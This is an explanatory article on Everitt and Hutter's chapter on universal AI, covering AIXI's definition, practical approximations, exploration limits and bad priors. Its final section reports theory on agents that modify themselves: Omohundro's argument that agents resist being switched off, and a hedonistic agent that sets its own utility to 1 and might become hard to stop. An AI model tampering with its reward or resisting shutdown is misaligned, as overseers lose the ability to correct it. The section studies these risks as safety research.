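# Everitt and Hutter's "Universal Artificial Intelligence: Practical Agents and Fundamental Challenges"

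## The chapter and the agent it describes

Universal artificial intelligence (UAI) is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act in an environment it knows nothing about in advance. Its central object is AIXI, an idealised agent whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its experience. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Marcus Hutter developed the theory in the early 2000s from an account of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. "Universal Artificial Intelligence: Practical Agents and Fundamental Challenges" (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) is a 32-page chapter that introduces the theory, surveys programs that approximate AIXI, and discusses what the theory implies for the safety of machines that act on their own. Everitt and Hutter were both at the Australian National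 University when they wrote it.

The chapter's emphasis comes partly from the book it appeared in, *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018). The book collects work by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and military officers on when people can rely on autonomous systems. Scholz and Reid worked at the Defence Science and Technology Group, part of Australia's Department of Defence, which paid to make the book free to read. In the foreword, Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, asked why the robots people had predicted for a century were still scarce, and whether the obstacle was unpredictable surroundings, a lack of intelligence or a lack of trust. The preface is dated March 2017 and the foreword April 2017, and the chapter's latest references are from 2016, so Everitt and Hutter probably wrote it in 2016 or early 2017.

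Everitt and Hutter argue that a capable autonomous system can do a lot of unintended harm if its makers build it carelessly, and that engineers could rule out unsafe designs early if they worked from a theory that let them prove how an agent will behave. They want universal artificial intelligence (UAI) to do for artificial intelligence roughly what set theory did for mathematics and Turing machines did for computer science. But nobody can build AIXI, the ideal agent UAI describes, so proofs about it may not apply to real systems. Everitt and Hutter grant that no practical agent may match the ideal, and reply that it still helps to know what behaviour an agent is striving towards. How much it helps must depend on how closely real systems resemble AIXI, and they give no way of measuring that.

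Everitt and Hutter build the agent from four components: a framework for how it interacts with its environment, a method of learning, a goal, and a method of planning. In their view, logical deduction, which dominated early AI research, needs no separate component because it emerges from planning once the learning component is in place.

### Histories in place of states

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ. The sequence so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, is called the history, written h. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action from the history. An environment μ is a rule that assigns a probability μ(eₜ | h aₜ) to each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The definition requires only that the sets of actions and percepts be finite. A chess program fits it, with moves as actions and board positions as percepts,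 and so do a share-trading program and a robot with a camera.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning from reward, usually starts from a narrower model, the Markov decision process. In this model, the world is always in some state s, which the agent can observe, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ depends only on the current state s and the current action a.

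Working with histories removes several of those restrictions. The agent need not see the whole state. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a shopper at the supermarket who has to remember what is in the fridge at home. There may be infinitely many states, and an action may take effect after any delay. The rules may also change over time, as when a sharp turn of the wheel works on a dry summer road but has a different result on a slippery winter one. A smaller benefit is simpler notation, because a policy takes the entire history as input. One fixed policy therefore covers everything the agent will ever learn, whereas the standard treatment needs a sequence of changing policies.

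Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls each complete history a state. Every state then occurs at most once in the agent's life, so the agent cannot learn by returning to a state many times and counting what follows. Hutter has in mind a lifetime of up to 2³² steps, far fewer than the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept at any one step. Such an agent has to generalise from the start, and it needs a principle for doing so.

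### From Epicurus and Occam to a weighting of programs

The principle comes from two old rules that conflict. Epicurus taught that we should keep every theory consistent with the data. Occam's razor, as people usually read it, is the rule that we should keep only the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use a wristwatch to show the problem with following Epicurus alone. If the watch reads one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or a friend may have put the watch forward three hours as a joke. Anyone who gave all such explanations equal credence couldn't use a watch to tell the time. Occam's razor alone is too strict, since it rules out theories that no evidence has refuted. It also leaves the word "simplest" undefined.

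Thomas Bayes's rule allows a compromise, in which every theory stays but some start with more credit than others. For a hypothesis H and data D,

Pr(H | D) = Pr(H) · Pr(D | H) / Σᵢ Pr(Hᵢ) · Pr(D | Hᵢ).

The belief in a hypothesis H after seeing the data is proportional to the prior belief in H times the probability that H assigned to the data. This rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider or how much prior belief each should get.

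Solomonoff's answer was to allow every computer program as a hypothesis. A deterministic environment turns actions into percepts, just as a program turns inputs into outputs, so each program p can describe a possible environment. Any ordinary programming language can express every computable rule, which satisfies Epicurus's principle. Simplicity is measured by the program's length ℓ(p) in bits. This length depends on the programming language, and a bad choice of language can be harmful for an agent that acts.

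Solomonoff gave each program the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so every extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this weight from an assumption of indifference. They assume that some program of at most L bits runs the world, and they treat all 2^L strings of L bits as equally likely. A program of ℓ bits begins 2^(L−ℓ) of those strings, and the bits that follow it don't affect its output. Its share is therefore 2^(L−ℓ) / 2^L, or 2^(−ℓ), which is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Indifference between strings, which is Epicurus's attitude, thus leads to Occam's preference for short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, but the argument assumes that programs are the right hypotheses and that bit strings are the right things to be indifferent between.

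Hutter extended Solomonoff's scheme, which predicts a sequence that the observer cannot influence, to environments that respond to actions. The result is the universal distribution M:

M(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that outputs e₁…eₜ when its input is a₁…aₜ.

To predict the next percept, divide:

M(eₜ | h aₜ) = M(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) / M(e₁…eₜ₋₁ | a₁…aₜ₋₁).

This is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next output is eₜ. (The shares can add up to less than one, because some programs never produce a next output.)

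Every program in the sum is deterministic, but M can still model chance because a weighted mixture of definite hypotheses yields probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine someone who knows that one of two doors hides a cat and the other a dog, and who is 60 per cent confident that the cat is behind the left one. That person predicts a cat behind the left door with probability 0.6, although neither hypothesis is random. For the passive case, they report that a mixture over all computable random environments gives the same distribution as M up to a constant factor.

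### How quickly the predictions become right

The chapter relies on the theorem that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. For any computable environment μ (one whose probabilities some program can calculate) and any sequence of actions, the difference between M(eₜ | h aₜ) and μ(eₜ | h aₜ) goes to zero with probability 1 as t grows. The theorem requires no further assumption.

Everitt and Hutter cite the result without a proof, but the reasoning is short for a deterministic environment. If the true environment is a program of ℓ bits, the total weight of the programs that fit the history is at most 1 at first and never falls below 2^(−ℓ), because the true program always fits. At every step, the agent predicts the percept that M makes most probable. If the prediction is wrong, the percept that occurred had at most half of the remaining weight behind it, so at least half of that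 weight disappears. This can happen at most ℓ times, so an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe will cause at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long the agent runs.

Rathmanner and Hutter state the same idea in a form that directly implies convergence. The amounts by which M's probability for the percept that occurs falls short of 1, summed over all time, total at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence (its Kolmogorov complexity). Because the sum is finite, the shortfalls must shrink to zero. The bound can be very pessimistic. If the environment repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe, the bound allows errors on the order of a million, but hardly any remain after the first showing because the rest of the sequence is a copy.

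In random environments, error is measured differently, by how far M's probabilities are from the true ones. For percepts with two possible values, Hutter gives Solomonoff's bound, which limits the expected squared differences between M's probability and the true one, summed over all time, to ½ K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

Everitt and Hutter slightly overstate the result when they write that M makes only a finite number of prediction errors on an infinite sequence. This is true in deterministic environments, but even a predictor that knows a coin is fair will be wrong half the time. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the accurate version. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E + O(√E), so the excess grows no faster than the square root of E. Hutter shows that this excess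 is at most 2K(μ) ln 2 + 2√(E · K(μ) ln 2). For an environment of 100 bits in which the informed predictor has made 10,000 errors, the bound allows about 1,800 more, and the proportion falls as E rises. These results are strong, but they count steps of interaction and leave out the computing time each prediction would take.

### Reward, value and planning

An agent that only predicts has no basis for choosing between actions. Everitt and Hutter therefore split each percept into an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. A chess agent could get a reward for winning, and a self-driving car for reaching its destination safely. They hold that designers can communicate essentially any goal this way, and much of the chapter's discussion of safety depends on that claim. However, they note that a beginner at chess may play for a very long time before it wins by accident, so small rewards for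 moves in the right direction speed up learning.

The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite and makes early reward count more than late reward. With γ = 0.9, the sum cannot exceed 10, and a reward 100 steps away keeps only about 0.00003 of its weight. With γ = 0.99, it keeps more than a third. An agent sacrifices large later rewards for small immediate ones if γ is too low, and puts things off if γ is too high. The value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is the expectation of this sum when π chooses the actions and μ generates the percepts.

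If the agent knows μ, it can lay out a tree of possible futures that branches at every action and every percept. Working back from the far end, it averages over percepts according to their probabilities and takes the maximum over actions, a procedure called expectimax. Because of discounting, the tree only needs to reach a limited depth, the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, everything beyond the next 66 steps adds at most 0.01 to the value. The resulting policy has the highest V(π, μ), and Everitt and Hutter call the agent that follows it AIμ. The procedure is conceptually simple but takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. With two actions and two percepts, a tree 66 steps deep has about 5 × 10³⁹ branches.

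### AIXI

AIXI is the same plan with the universal distribution in the place of the true environment:

- AIμ follows the policy π that maximises V(π, μ).
- AIXI follows the policy π that maximises V(π, M).

That substitution is the whole definition. Hutter writes it out in one line for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discounting. In the notation used here, the action at step t is

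arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the last sum runs over the programs that reproduce all the percepts up to step m from the actions up to step m. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax tree, and the final sum is M.

A tiny case shows how the parts work together. Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32, which add up to 5/32, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can go left or right. The 3-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and the 5-bit program predicts the reverse. An AIXI that looks one step ahead computes

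- left: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

and goes left. If the reward is 1, the 5-bit program has made a false prediction and drops out of the sum. If the reward is 0, the 3-bit program drops out, and on the next move the agent relies entirely on its rival.

AIXI weights each program's predicted rewards by that program's probability, so its choice can differ from the action with the highest reward under the most probable program. If the 3-bit program predicted a reward of only 0.2 for left and the other predictions stayed the same, left would be worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and right would still be worth 0.2. The agent would go right because of a hypothesis to which it assigns a probability of only one in five.

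Everitt and Hutter conclude that AIXI "defines the optimal behaviour in any computable, unknown environment". They argue that AIXI always acts as well as its current knowledge allows, and that because M converges to μ, its behaviour will converge to that of AIμ, which knows the environment from the start. In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected the claim to be true, and the sense in which AIXI is optimal remains in dispute. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still call AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour.

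No computer can run AIXI. M is a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which run for ever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them in advance. Some incomputable quantities are still limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guesses and eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter showed that M's predictions are limit computable but AIXI's choice of action is not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and proving a tie is harder than approximating either value. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future counts only the cases in which the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version by changing the definition of value and requiring the agent only to come within a small margin ε of the best achievable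 value.

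## Programs that approximate AIXI, and the limits of its optimality

No one can bound AIXI's running time in advance, even for the version that tolerates a small error. A program that must choose a move within seconds therefore has to replace the search through all possible futures and the sum over all programs. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Everitt and Hutter call the most direct approximation of AIXI, replaces each with an existing algorithm. Veness, Ng and colleagues built it and tested it on nine small games in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009).

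### Sampling futures and weighing contexts

MC-AIXI-CTW plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Each simulation starts from the current history and moves down a tree of alternating actions and percepts, sampling the percepts from the agent's current model of the environment. When it reaches a history that no earlier simulation visited, it adds a branch there and plays random actions up to a fixed horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average at every branch along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

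The search concentrates on promising actions without ignoring the others. At each branching point it picks the action with the highest score,

average return + C · √(log T / Tₐ),

where the average is on a scale from 0 to 1, T counts the visits to that point, Tₐ counts the times the search tried action a there, and C sets the strength of the bonus for neglected actions. Suppose that after 100 visits one action has an average of 0.6 from 90 trials and another has 0.5 from 10. With C = 1, their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the second action gets the next simulation. With enough simulations and a suitable C, the averages converge to the values that the full expectimax tree would give.

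Context tree weighting (CTW) supplies the model. It treats the history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it, the context. If the context 0011 has occurred three times and a 1 followed twice, the estimated probability of another 1 is (2 + ½)/(3 + 1) = 0.625. Choosing the context length is difficult because longer contexts are more precise but recur less often, and so provide less data. The best length also varies. Everitt and Hutter imagine a listener who is unsure whether a word was "cup" or "cop". After "fill the" it was surely "cup", but after "from the" the listener also needs the preceding verb, since people drink from cups and run from cops.

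A context tree is a rule for how far back to look. For example, one tree looks at only the latest bit if that bit is 1, and at the latest two bits if it is 0. CTW averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth D. Like M, it uses prior weights based on length, giving each tree a weight of 2 to the minus the length of its code in bits. The code has a 1 for each branching point and a 0 for each end point above the maximum depth. With D = 3, the example tree has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32.

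There are 5 trees of depth 2 or less, 26 of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less, and the number roughly squares with each further level. CTW still computes the exact weighted average in time proportional to D. It keeps one large tree in which each node n, standing for a context, stores the probability

P(n) = ½ · K(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1).

K(n) is the probability of the bits seen in context n, computed from the counts at n alone, and n0 and n1 are the contexts one bit longer. At the maximum depth, P(n) = K(n). At other nodes, half the weight goes to trees that stop at n and half to trees that use longer contexts. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the large tree, so the computation per bit grows with D, not with the number of trees.

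### How well it played

The agent started each game without knowing its rules. It trained with many random moves, then Veness and colleagues switched these off and averaged its reward over 5,000 steps. The table lists the resources the agent used to reach near-optimal play on a workstation of the time, and the reward it earned.

| Game | Training steps | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per step |
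|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

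Kuhn poker is a three-card game in which the agent's best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent had essentially mastered the game. In Extended Tiger, the agent must listen from a chair to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, then stand up and open the other. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that compares only first moves, the agent's score in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On the other games, the simpler planner did as well or nearly as well, so those results mainly test the learning.

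The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received 16 bits per step instead of seeing the screen: four for adjacent walls, four for ghosts in line of sight, four for food in line of sight, three for the smell of food within two, three or four squares, and one for whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Everitt and Hutter note that the reduced view made the task easier to compute. The reduced view also somewhat weakens the claim of general learning, because people had already decided which features of the game were relevant.

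MC-AIXI-CTW cannot learn any dependency that reaches back more than D bits. In Pacman, each step takes 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward) and D was 96, so the agent's memory covered less than four steps. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The agent also planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for its calculations to capture the benefits of exploring, so they added random moves. After 100,000 steps of Pacman training, the chance of a random move was still 37 per cent.

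Later researchers have tried to widen the context. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) replaces the most recent bits with logical statements about the history, which makes it easier to build in background knowledge. Everitt and Hutter mention context trees with loops, which can remember events indefinitely but don't allow CTW's fast, exact calculation.

### States, returns and neural networks

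In feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter proposed in 2009, the agent searches for a function Φ that turns its history into a state, instead of predicting whole percepts. It prefers functions that predict reward well with few states, and then applies standard methods for Markov decision processes. If it uses the context tree with the greatest weight as Φ, it performs about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW. However, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that Hutter proved that a Φ which preserves nearly optimal behaviour exists for any environment, but not that an agent can learn it, and that the results on learning Φ do not cover how the agent chooses actions.

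Compress and Control, which Veness and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play Atari games, including Pong and Q*bert, from the screen. These games were well beyond anything the other two approaches had managed. Everitt and Hutter class it as model-free, meaning it estimates the value of actions directly instead of predicting percepts and then planning, but Kim and Lee regard its method of estimating returns as model-based. The theoretical analysis of Compress and Control covers only environments whose full state is visible, and Everitt and Hutter noted that nobody had extended it to histories.

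Kim and Lee filled that gap in February 2026 with an agent they call Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). For each available action, AIQI uses a weighted mixture of predictors to predict the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random. An action's return is known only H steps later, so AIQI records returns at intervals of at least H steps and keeps a separate mixture for each starting point in the interval.

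Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best achievable value. For a margin of a tenth of the maximum value and γ = 0.9, their theorem requires that at most one action in a thousand be random. The proof assumes that the mixture contains the correct predictor. This is demanding because the returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. The known way to meet this condition uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

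A version of AIQI built from context trees earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, because it does no tree search. But Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per move on the grid and 200 on the other two games, and they acknowledge that it can play optimally with far more computation.

Everitt and Hutter also connected AIXI with deep learning. DeepMind's neural network DQN had learned to play 49 Atari games at human level from the screen and the score. It had little use for memory, because an Atari screen shows almost everything a player needs to know. For other tasks, they thought recurrent networks, which feed part of their output back in as input, were interesting approximations of AIXI. They were right that predicting sequences was important, but transformers, which Google researchers introduced in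 2017, took over from recurrent networks. Transformers access earlier parts of a sequence directly instead of passing information through a loop. Large language models use them to learn to predict text, and developers then often train the models further with rewards. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) followed AIXI's approach more closely by learning a predictive model of each game and planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

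Calling these systems approximations of AIXI is still only an analogy. There is no general bound on how far a trained network's predictions are from those of M. A language model has also been trained on a vast amount of human writing before it is used, whereas AIXI starts with only a prior that favors short programs.

### Why the best action may leave the agent ignorant

Even though M's predictions converge, AIXI is not guaranteed to come to act like AIμ. Everitt and Hutter explain later in the chapter that the predictions are only sure to become right for the actions the agent actually takes.

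Their example is whether to try a new restaurant. Say the old restaurant gives a reward of 0.6 every evening. The agent believes with probability 0.2 that the new one always gives 1, and with probability 0.8 that it always gives 0. One visit would settle the question. Staying with the old restaurant is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). Trying the new one, and going back if it is bad, is worth

0.2 · 1/(1 − γ) + 0.8 · γ · 0.6/(1 − γ) = (0.2 + 0.48γ)/(1 − γ).

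Trying the new restaurant has the larger value only if 0.2 + 0.48γ > 0.6, so γ must exceed 0.4/0.48, or about 0.83. With γ = 0.9, trying is worth 6.32 and staying 6.00, so the agent goes. With γ = 0.8, the values are 2.92 and 3.00, so the agent stays. If the new restaurant is excellent, this less patient agent loses 0.4 every evening for ever, and it never finds out because it learns nothing about the new one by eating at the old one. More patience helps, but even with γ = 0.99, an agent that gives the new restaurant less than a 1.5 per cent chance of being excellent will not go.

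Both agents are Bayes-optimal, since each does what is best by its own beliefs. Asymptotic optimality is an objective standard: the agent must eventually do as well as one that knew the environment. Everitt and Hutter report that no agent can in general meet both standards. However long the history, some computable environment fits it perfectly but gives a large reward for an action that the agent has abandoned. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking for such environments, but a Bayes-optimal agent stops when it expects to lose more reward by checking than it would gain. Laurent Orseau used this to show that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

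The conflict is asymmetrical. Kim and Lee prove that an agent which eventually stays within ε of the best value in every environment of a class also eventually comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value for a mixture of that class. Thorough exploration therefore lowers the agent's expected value, judged by its own beliefs, early on but not in the long run.

### Bad priors

AIXI's beliefs depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. But Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice can do permanent harm when the agent also acts.

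For any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, one can define an environment ν that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A new mixture that gives ν a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2 is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so its experience cannot change their relative weights. Deviating earns nothing if ν is true and at most the maximum reward otherwise. The ordinary mixture has only ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight, so with ε = 0.01 the expected reward from deviating is less than 1 per cent of the maximum. AIXI follows π as long as the expected reward from doing so is higher than that. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They also prove that, for agents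 with a finite lifetime, every policy is an AIXI policy under some universal mixture.

The result undermines the claim that AIXI *defines* optimal behaviour, even though nobody would choose such a prior by accident. Defending the claim requires a rule for choosing the programming language, and Everitt and Hutter cite a failed attempt to find an objective one. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, since Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones.

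A more substantial guarantee is that AIXI is self-optimising where this is possible. If some policy converges to optimal value in every environment of a class, given experience that another policy collected, then AIXI with a mixture over that class does so too. AIQI lacks this property. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, an agent receives a reward of 1 if it repeats the right action to the end, 0 if it starts with the right action but later takes a wrong one, and a small reward if it starts with any other action. AIQI learns to avoid the right first action if its experience comes from a policy that usually makes a mistake later.

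### Three ways to explore more

The simplest remedy is for the agent to act at random for periods. With the right amount of randomness, it is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero. Shortfalls can recur forever if they become rare enough. But random exploration is slow. Everitt and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent that heads straight for the unknown spot reaches it in 6 steps, while one that moves at random takes 2⁶, or 64, steps on average. By the same rule, reaching a spot 20 steps away would take about a million random steps.

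An optimistic agent explores by keeping a finite but growing set of possible environments and acting as if it were in the one that offers the most reward. If that reward is not available, the agent finds out by pursuing it. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that for a finite class of deterministic environments the shortfall itself disappears. This result does not fully extend to all computable environments. Kim and Lee cite a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that its shortfall will eventually stay below a margin smaller than ¼.

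Thompson sampling is closer to AIXI. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In the restaurant example, it would draw the good restaurant one time in five and so learn the truth after about five draws, whatever its discount factor. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected shortfall goes to zero for any countable class of environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues still recommend this remedy for AIXI's bad priors.

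All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent that has destroyed its only source of reward counts as optimal from then on, because nothing better is available. Regret is a stricter measure that compares the agent's total reward with what it could have earned from the start. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that the agent can always undo its mistakes.

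Some mistakes in the real world are irreversible. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will with probability 1 end up destroyed or incapacitated. To be sure of discovering every hidden reward, an agent has to keep trying things that might lead to one, and some of those things are traps. They propose instead an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, less and less often as it learns, but they guarantee only that it will come to perform about as well as the mentor.

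## Agents that can change or lose themselves

An agent that acts in the real world may change itself as well as its surroundings. A robot could plug itself into a terminal and patch its own code, or a Mars rover could drive into a rock and damage its computer. Everitt and Hutter write that AI systems at the time were not close to looking for ways to modify themselves, but they expect future systems to gain that ability. They worry that an agent might replace its goal with an easier one, which would probably be useless to the people who built it.

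### Why an agent might protect its goal

In a well-known argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. An agent deciding whether to change its utility function has to judge the change by the one it has now. If it values winning at chess, it will expect a future self with other values to win less often, so it will see the change as a loss.

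In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that rewards it for storing a different one. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Omohundro used similar reasoning to predict that agents will try to improve themselves and will resist being switched off. A better algorithm helps an agent for the rest of its existence, and a chess robot can't play chess while it is off.

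### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's next policy πₜ₊₁ or utility function uₜ₊₁. An agent that doesn't modify itself sets πₜ₊₁ = πₜ or uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history.

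A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these scores. Let h′ be the history after the next action and percept, and let V(h′, π) be the value of continuing from there with policy π. The three agents value an action differently:

- A hedonistic agent uses E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]. It judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
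- An ignorant agent uses E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)]. It judges everything by its current utility function, and assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions even if it has just replaced that policy.
- A realistic agent uses E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]. It also judges everything by its current utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will choose the later actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ = 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and an agent indifferent to the result earns 0.1.

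| Agent | Value of leaving its utility function alone | Value of setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects a utility of 1 at every step afterwards, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The first theorem generalises this by showing that a policy that always sets the utility function to 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any environment, because no policy can score more than 1 per step. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues fear that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop. It might also not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which outcome to expect.

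The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two options. It gives both a value of 5 because it assumes that its present policy will go on playing good chess after the command. According to the second theorem, two policies that differ only in a self-modification always have the same value for an ignorant agent. This is because neither the current utility function nor the predicted percepts depend on the modification, and the formula leaves out its effect on later actions. Such an agent has no incentive to corrupt itself, but it may do so by accident.

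The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. If it changed the function, it would earn 0.5 from its present move and then 0.1 per step from a successor whose utility no longer depends on chess, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. According to the third theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, any policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good as those of the first, judged by the original utility function.

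The proof starts with an agent whose current policy is optimal by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse after some possible percept. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so adopting that policy would lower the expected value, and an optimal agent will reject it. Any policy the agent does adopt must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a new policy may contain bad instructions for situations that will never arise.

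Bill Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that some optimal policy does not modify itself, a weaker result that also holds for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, however it breaks ties. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic formula is the expected value of the original utility function. Designers don't need to penalize self-modification, provided that the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its present goal.

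A blanket penalty would also rule out useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster without altering what it does. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Everitt and Hutter report the claim that the machine will eventually become optimal, but they point to limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine may be unable to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who claim some progress on this problem. Everitt and Hutter also warn that a self-improving agent may become more intelligent than its designers expected.

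### The price of a stable goal

The third theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. This is harmless, because an agent that declines to misuse unlimited power will also decline to misuse less. But the theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn which actions affect its own workings. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that tampers with its percepts while leaving its utility function alone.

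The guarantee also depends on the agent always finding the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails if the agent makes even small mistakes. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may adopt a policy that is useless from step 67 onwards, because those steps lie beyond its effective horizon. In general, if an agent tolerates errors of ε, its loss in value from step t onwards can reach ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum possible value of 1/(1 − γ).

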